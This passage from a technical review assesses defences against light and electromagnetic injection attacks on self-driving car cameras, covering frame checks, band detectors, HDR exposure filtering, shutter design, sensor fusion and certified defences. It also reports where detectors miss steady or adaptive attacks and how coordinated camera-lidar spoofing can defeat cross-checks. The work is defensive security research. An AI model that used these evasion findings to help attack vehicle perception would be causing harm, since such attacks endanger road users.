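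The team designed GhostStripe, their flickering-lamp attack, to keep the stripes steady on the sign, and it often got past this check. When the check wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean sequences, it missed 55.6% of the untargeted attacks and 73.3% of the targeted ones. A stricter threshold cut the misses to 4% and 13.4%, but wrongly flagged 15% and 19.5% of clean sequences, respectively. Simpler versions of the attack, with less stable stripes, hardly ever got through. The check makes an attack harder to carry out, but it can't detect one that produces the same wrong answer in every frame.

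Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, trained a network to compare successive frames and the overlapping views of three cameras. In a driving simulator, the network correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of three attacks. The attacks were blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, strips of false colour from electromagnetic interference, and digital edits that add ghost objects.

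The perfect score is weak evidence about any other attack, because the network was tested on the same three attacks it had trained on, and none of them used injected light. The team also tried a general method that had not been trained on the attacks, and it could distinguish only the blur from clean images. They assumed, too, that the attacker didn't know about the detector.

### Recognising the bands themselves

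A general measure of change does not distinguish a band from other movement, but a band has a distinctive shape. Köhler and colleagues built a detector for bands from the object-detection network that a car already runs. The first layer of such a network responds to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, so it should also respond to the edges of a band.

The team attached a small branch after this layer. It has 32 more filters, a step that keeps only each filter's strongest response across the picture, and an output that indicates whether the frame is under attack. Keeping only the strongest response discards its position, so the branch can recognise a band at any height. The team trained only the branch and left the rest of the object detector unchanged.

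The researchers overlaid about 6,500 light patterns, recorded with one camera, on frames from 180 driving videos. They kept some patterns and frames out of training, then tested four versions of the detector on 3,560 frames.

| Object detector and its base network | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 | +0.57% |
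| SSD, Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 | +0.13% |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 | −0.11% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 | +1.38% |

The branch adds negligible computing time. One of the figures is negative because the measurements varied by four or five percentage points, far more than the branch added.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If half the test frames were clean, 11 false alarms would be a rate of about 0.6%, or roughly one every five or six seconds at 30 frames a second. So a car would have to wait for several alarms close together before it reacted.

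Köhler and colleagues did not test the branch on a camera that was not used in training. A different lens, sensor and image signal processor would change the colour of the bands, the sharpness of their edges and the glare around them. They also did not test it on frames in which a camera recorded the scene and the injected light together. Their overlays left out the faintest light, so the branch may have learned to recognise the artificial edge where the overlay stops.

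Its accuracy on real attacks is therefore likely to be lower, though how much lower is unknown. For example, the neural detector that Guo and colleagues trained on simulated stripes did much worse on real images. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by recording light patterns with each camera model it sells.

Köhler and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attacker. Someone with the same camera and a copy of the detector could search for bands that hide objects without triggering the detector. Because a band has only a few adjustable properties, a laboratory could test the detector over the whole practical range of heights, strengths and colours, and report where it fails. These results would be much better evidence than a single accuracy figure.

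Guo and colleagues' hand-written rule, which did better on real images, relies on the geometry of the rolling shutter. It compares the colour of each row of a sign with the rows above and below, and looks for rows where nearly the whole row changes in the same direction. If these rows fill more than a tenth of the sign's height, it reports an attack. The rule took 7.7 milliseconds per sign on a type of computer common in self-driving cars, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

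A laser band also changes whole rows together, so a similar rule might detect it. However, the team tested only stripes on signs, and a full road scene contains many more horizontal edges, such as bridges and kerbs, that could cause false alarms. Even on signs, the researchers had to ignore the top and bottom fifths because long straight borders looked like stripes. Flickering street lamps could also cause false alarms, although the team saw no stripes from them on signs when they surveyed city roads.

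### Checks on the raw data

Some evidence of an attack exists only inside the camera. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, looked for it in pixels that never appear in the picture. Many sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to set the black level. If their readings suddenly vary, the cause must be something other than the scene.

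Manufacturers rarely give outsiders access to these pixels, so the team imitated them by covering ordinary ones. Electromagnetic interference raised the standard deviation of the readings from 1.5 to about 40 on average. The team tested four sensors, each with a threshold at which misses and false alarms were equally common. Both error rates were between 0.9% and 4.2%.

They calculate that an attack has almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row, but this assumes that the frames are independent. Interference too weak to detect in one frame will probably be too weak in the next.

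This check cannot detect injected light, because the cover keeps the light from reaching the pixels underneath. The exposed pixels provide no fixed reference, because their readings depend on the scene.

Temporal HDR does provide a useful comparison, because the camera records the same scene several times. In the earlier example of FLASH, the pulsed-light attack, a dark spot gave 0.3 units per millisecond in the short exposure and 2.8 in the long one. If the camera discards the long exposure before merging, it gets the correct value of 0.3, but the spot will be noisier than usual because the short exposure collected little light.

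Domeke and colleagues tested this idea in their own software, which merged three exposures of simulated night scenes. A filter compared the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and left out any exposure that differed too much. The team corrupted the longest exposure in 756 cases, and the filter rejected it every time. It never rejected a clean exposure. The median brightness error of the merged picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

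This test was favourable because the extra light was always in the same exposure and no other. Real pulses can reach several exposures, but the filter can reject only one. The filter also needs a trustworthy reference, and recent frames may be corrupted too once an attack has lasted a while. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary changes in lighting can make exposures disagree. If the filter then rejects a good exposure, it needlessly makes the picture worse.

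The prototype also added a delay of about 109 milliseconds per frame, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. The team had not optimised the code, so this is probably the easiest of the problems to fix.

They also suggest shifting the start of each exposure by a small random amount, so that regular pulses can't keep hitting the same exposures. They did not test this, but they did try random flashes on a camera with regular timing, which is somewhat like aiming regular flashes at a camera with random timing. The random flashes never made the Wyze security camera switch on its lamps, whereas FLASH did so in every trial. Random timing might therefore protect that camera, but it could disrupt systems that expect frames at fixed intervals.

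Domeke and colleagues don't expect FLASH to work directly on single-shot HDR sensors, though enough light would still blind them.

### Changing the shutter

With a global shutter, a flash brightens all the rows or none, so no band can form. Light that is strong enough still saturates the frame, and the attack becomes what Köhler and colleagues call simple blinding.

That is still an improvement for the defender, because their frame comparison caught every blinding attack. It may also help with traffic lights. In a preliminary experiment by Yan and colleagues, the software was much less confident that it had found a traffic light under wide stripes than under narrow ones. A missing light is less dangerous than a misread one, because the car can check its map. A global shutter would not fix the weakness in temporal HDR, because a pulse can still light one exposure and miss the next.

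Yan and colleagues also suggest keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in random order. In the earlier example, a short flash reached the three rows that were collecting light at that moment. These are normally neighbours, such as rows 500, 501 and 502, so the light forms a band. In a random order they might be rows 112, 480 and 903, and the same amount of light would no longer cover a whole lamp.

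The team simulated this on an image with a coloured stripe. The stripe scattered over the whole picture, and they concluded that the attack would be ineffective. They supported this with a pair of images from before and after the change, but reported no recognition rate or test with a real sensor.

Scattered bright rows should be easier to repair than a band of them. A median filter three rows high can remove a single bright row between two clean ones, whereas a five-row band needs a filter at least 11 rows high. But this works only if the flash reaches few rows. If a long exposure lets it reach 300 of 1,000 rows, every object in the picture loses about 30% of its rows, and only about half of the affected rows have clean neighbours on both sides.

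Random order may also be less useful against attacks that hide objects. In the simulations by Köhler and colleagues, many narrow bands hid more objects than a few wide ones with the same total area. Scattering a band into separate rows might therefore hide more objects. Yan and colleagues were considering a different attack and did not test this.

Reading the rows in a random order also makes the edges of moving objects ragged. In the first section's example, a passing car appears to lean because it moves 30 centimetres while the sensor reads all its rows. In a random order, neighbouring rows are read on average a third of the readout time apart, so the car's edge jumps by about 10 centimetres from one row to the next. A model trained on ordinary pictures might perform badly on such images.

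Software that knows the row order can correct some of this. In *Coded Rolling Shutter Photography* (2010), Gu, Hitomi and colleagues simulated a sensor that read alternate rows in separate passes. They estimated the movement between the passes and used that estimate to remove most of the lean. Errors remained where one object passed in front of another.

The hardware may not need to be expensive. In the same paper, Gu and colleagues argue that the row order can be changed just by altering the logic of the address generator, the circuit that selects which row to reset and read. Their own chip was still in development at the time. Other researchers later built a sensor with flexible exposure, described in *High-speed imaging using CMOS image sensor with quasi pixel-wise exposure* (2016). It controls exposure by rows and columns within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and its designers used it to reconstruct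 high-speed video, not for security.

Yan and colleagues also propose starting each frame at a random row, but they did not simulate this. The rows stay in sequence, so a flash still produces a solid band, but at a different height in each frame. If the band covered the lamp for one starting row in ten, the software would misread the light in about 10% of frames, but the chance of misreading five consecutive frames would be one in 100,000. The changing answers could also trigger the entropy check.

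This would not help against the bands in Köhler and colleagues' attack, which already fall at random heights. It would also be weaker at night, when a tall band may cover the lamp for most starting rows. Moving objects would show a break where the last row exposed meets the first.

### Infrared filters

An infrared filter stops attacks such as the laser reflections in *Invisible Reflections*, but it does nothing against visible lasers or coloured lamps.

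An infrared-blocking filter worsens the camera's vision in the dark. Suppose a pixel imaging an unlit road collects 36 photons without a filter, nine of them infrared. The random fluctuation is about 6 photons, or a sixth of the signal. With the filter, the pixel collects 27 photons and the fluctuation is about a fifth of the signal. The loss is much greater for a security camera that lights the scene with its own infrared lamp, because the filter blocks most of the light the camera needs. A filter that moves aside after dark would preserve night vision but leave the camera open to infrared attacks at night.

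### What can protect cameras already in use?

For existing cameras, software is usually the only practical option. The table compares the main remedies but omits the check on covered pixels because that check cannot detect light.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main drawback | Existing cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing successive frames | Blinding | Misses most thin bands | Software update |
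| Checking whether labels change | Unstable stripes | Misses steady attacks | Software update |
| Köhler and colleagues' added branch | Bands | Not tested on real attacked scenes | Software update, probably with new training data |
| Rejecting an exposure | FLASH | Tested with only one corrupted exposure | Only if the manufacturer can change the merging step |
| Single-shot HDR | FLASH | Strong light can still blind it | New sensor |
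| Global shutter | Bands | More expensive sensor | New camera |
| Random row order or starting row | Stripes aimed at one object | Distorts moving objects | New sensor logic |
| Infrared filter | Infrared light | Poorer night vision | Possible if one fits over the lens |

The global shutter is the best-supported defence against bands, because it prevents them by design and the one global-shutter camera that Köhler and colleagues tested showed none. But they note that it costs more to build, and that replacing cameras already in use costs more still. Guo and colleagues report that both Tesla and Baidu's Apollo project use rolling-shutter cameras, so the problem affects vehicles already on the road. For those vehicles, the added branch is the most promising remedy because it needs almost no extra computation, but someone first needs to test it with real light on the cameras it is meant to protect.

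A brief search found no production camera with a defence designed to stop injected light. Manufacturers keep much of their processing secret, so some cameras may already have one. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed that their check on covered pixels was feasible to deploy. However, they name no product that uses the check, and it would protect only against electromagnetic interference.

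## Checking the camera against other sensors

If injected light erases part of the scene from a picture, no software that uses only that picture can reliably recover that part. Another sensor may still have measured what the camera missed. Many automated vehicles already combine data from several sensors, a technique called sensor fusion.

Cameras record colour, texture and lettering, but a single picture gives only indirect evidence of distance. Lidar measures distance directly and produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works in fog and rain but picks up much less detail.

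*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, describes two main designs for combining sensors. In early fusion, the system combines raw or lightly processed data, for example by matching each lidar point to a pixel, and runs one detector on the result. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches their detections.

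### Merging evidence and catching errors

A vehicle can use a second sensor to improve an estimate or to catch an error. Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 26 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, and lidar puts it at 20 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. A standard way to merge the two is to weight each distance by one over the square of its error:

(26/2² + 20/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 21.2 metres

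The merged distance is close to the lidar's because the lidar is more precise. But if an attack makes the camera's software report 26 metres with a stated error of only 0.5 metres, the merged distance rises to 24.8 metres. Merging reduces ordinary random errors, but it can give a false reading more weight than an accurate one if the false reading has a smaller stated error.

Cross-checking instead measures how much the sensors disagree. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing the difference between the two distances by the sum of their errors. In the example, the attack raises this score from 6/3 = 2 to 6/1.5 = 4. The false confidence that distorts the merged distance therefore also makes the conflict easier to detect.

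The system also needs a rule for when the camera and lidar disagree. If it brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, an attack that hides the pedestrian from the camera fails as long as the lidar still detects them, but a false pedestrian in either sensor's data stops the car. If it brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, a false one in a single sensor's data has no effect, but hiding a real one from either sensor prevents braking.

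### What lidar and radar cannot check

The case for sensor fusion is that an attack on the camera leaves the other sensors accurate. This argument is strongest for solid objects. The bands that Köhler and colleagues produced could hide a pedestrian from a camera's object detector but would not stop lidar pulses from bouncing off the pedestrian.

Lidar and radar cannot reliably read the lettering on a sign or tell a red light from a green one, so they offer little protection against the traffic-light attack. A second review, *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), lists the conditions an attack must meet to affect driving. For many attacks on object detection, one condition is that the false reading remains after the vehicle combines data from its sensors, but the review lists no such condition for attacks on signs or traffic lights.

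For signs, they do list a lack of map data as a condition. A map can record a permanent stop sign, but not a temporary speed limit or the current colour of a traffic light. A second camera could check the colour if the attacker's light missed that camera or affected it differently, for instance because it had a global shutter.

### When the camera dominates

Accurate data from a second sensor helps only if the system uses it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five models that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They added simulated blur and lens distortion, rather than injected light, to recorded camera images and left the radar data unchanged.

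Under strong blur, both object detectors lost about a quarter of their mean average precision, which fell from 0.473 to about 0.353 for one and from 0.363 to about 0.271 for the other. One distance model's average error rose about fivefold.

Under most of the strongest attacks, both detectors levelled off at about 75% of their original score. The loss in front of the car was probably much worse than a quarter, because the dataset's vehicles carry six cameras and the team altered only the front one. One would expect an overall score near 75% of the original if the detectors lost nearly everything in the front camera's view and kept the rest.

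The detectors relied little on radar. When the team removed 70% of the radar points instead, precision fell by less than 3%. Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the system may therefore discard the radar reading that could have revealed the error.

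Adding a corrupted sensor can be worse than leaving it out. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports this for lidar-camera models, where sensor failures and calibration drift lowered a standard quality score by 5 to 16 percentage points. A model that estimated each sensor's reliability lost only 1.2 points under sensor failures. These results are for faults, not attacks, and an attacker could try to make the false data look reliable.

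### Deciding which sensor is wrong

The disagreement score shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor to ignore. It is the same whether the camera reports 26 metres and the lidar 20 or the reverse, if their expected errors stay the same. Comparing the sensors' confidence may not identify the faulty one, because an attacked sensor can still report high confidence in a wrong answer. A camera under optical injection also delivers its frames on time and in the correct format, so a check for missing or damaged data would not detect the attack.

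Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and checking which sensor's data differ from the prediction. They did not test this. The check might expose a sudden attack, but the prediction would be unreliable if the earlier data were already false.

A third sensor allows a majority vote if the attacker has not affected two of the three. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that cross-checking always depends on some sensors being uncompromised. It also describes fusion systems in which one sensor largely determines the result, so attacking that sensor can be enough, however many others there are.

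### Attacks on lidar and coordinated attacks

An attacker can also fool lidar with laser pulses that imitate reflections, which may add false objects or hide real ones. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, such attacks cover a limited range of angles and produce a limited number of points. False objects close to the car are especially hard to fake because they need dense, precise data. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or mark them to recognise their own reflections, although researchers have found attacks on some of these lidars too.

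An attack on lidar alone can defeat camera-lidar fusion. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the frustum attack, which compromised all eight perception algorithms it was tested on, including some that combined the two sensors. Cameras are poor at judging distance, so the attack's false lidar points can agree with the picture if they lie in the same direction as a real car, even though they put the car at the wrong distance.

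Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied a coordinated attack meant to make a camera and a lidar both register the same nonexistent object. They simulated it by editing 400 recorded driving scenes, adding a car or pedestrian to the picture and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. They did not build the attack or test it on real sensors. A detector called PointPillars reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

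The simulation assumes that the attacker has already produced convincing data in both sensors. The false objects came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so they were probably more convincing than anything an attacker could create with light. Khan, Islam and Hasan acknowledge in their review that infrared filters and saturated pixels could weaken a real attack.

Khan and Hasan report no tests with only one sensor's data altered, so the result also doesn't show that agreement between the sensors mattered. They describe their system as early fusion, but the review, which they co-wrote, names PointPillars as an example of a detector that uses lidar alone. If the version they tested ignored the camera image, the false lidar points alone explain the result. The study does illustrate that cross-checking sensors for disagreement cannot catch two false readings that agree.

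### How often have researchers tested fusion?

Both reviews found that researchers have rarely tested attacks against systems with sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's own position), researchers had tested only four against such a system.

Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of road vehicles. Only seven studies tested attacks on fusion systems, and some of those altered the data from just one sensor. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, but the review found that these proposals often lacked evidence that fusion would stop the attack studied.

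Neither review gives, in its main text, the total number of attacks that researchers tested for their effect on driving behaviour. Khan, Islam and Hasan count 15 studies with real-world tests, but a real-world test may show only a wrong detection, without involving a self-driving car.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain why a wrong detection may not affect driving, which means that tests of a detector alone can overstate the danger. A false object usually has to persist over several frames and appear close enough to the car to make it brake. Distorting the image of a nearby object is also harder, because the object covers more pixels and shows more detail. Other errors, such as a misread sign, matter only in certain situations.

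Checks against other sensors can also miss failures in the fusion step. In one demonstration with recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by a second. The fused detector then missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead, although the camera data was up to date.

### What certified fusion assumes

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a certified defence for models that combine several kinds of input. It assumes the attacker can alter the data from every sensor at once, but only a limited number of pixels or other elements in each.

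In one test, the model used a camera picture and a lidar depth image to identify the road. The defence randomly keeps 9,000 of the picture's 465,750 pixels and 1,000 from the depth image, then runs the model on those pixels. It does this 100 times and takes a vote on each part of the picture.

The proof works only if enough of the random samples miss all the altered pixels. Each sample contains about 1.93% of the camera's pixels, so if the attacker alters 35 of them, the chance that a sample misses them all is

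(1 − 0.0193)³⁵ ≈ 0.51

With these settings, the proof covers attacks that alter at most about 35 camera pixels, even if the votes are unanimous and the depth image is untouched. A single row of the picture has 1,242 pixels, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a full-width band of light one pixel high. If the attacker can alter the whole picture, the theorem gives no guarantee, however accurate the lidar is.

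In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify camera-lidar systems against a different kind of change, in which the car ahead turns or moves closer or farther away. This alters the data from both sensors together. Using a driving simulator, they proved, in their best result for rotation, that the system would detect the car in every test case. The proof depends on an assumption about how smoothly the data changes, which they checked by experiment.

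The method tests many closely spaced angles or distances and uses random noise to cover the gaps between them. Let a be the largest remaining change in the picture, divided by the amount of noise added to the picture, and let b be the same ratio for the lidar data. The smoothed detector uses the median confidence over many noisy copies. After the change, this median cannot fall below the following percentile of the confidence scores at the tested positions:

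Φ(−√(a² + b²))

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the square root of a² + b² is 1, which gives the 16th percentile. The five-row band of light has a size of about 10. Even with a noise level of 1, a would be 10, and the percentile would be so close to zero that the guarantee would be useless. Accurate lidar data makes b zero but does not reduce a.

Fusion as a defence assumes that one sensor may be completely wrong while the others are accurate, but neither proof uses this assumption. A majority vote could provide a guarantee based on it. If three sensors would each give the right answer without an attack, two still do when the attacker controls only one. But each sensor must be able to give the answer alone, so lidar and radar can't help with the colour of a traffic light. A brief search found no newer certificate for fused sensors, but it may have missed one.

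### Vehicle cybersecurity rules

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess and reduce the cybersecurity risks of each type of vehicle, test their protective measures and monitor for attacks. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor, and the regulation sets no specific test for attacks that shine light into a camera.

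The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry out this kind of risk assessment. Engineers identify possible attacks, rate how feasible and harmful each would be, and decide how to deal with the risk. The standard doesn't require any particular technology, such as a global shutter, a second type of sensor or a detector for injected light. A manufacturer could in principle accept the risk of a light attack if it judged the attack impractical and documented its reasons.
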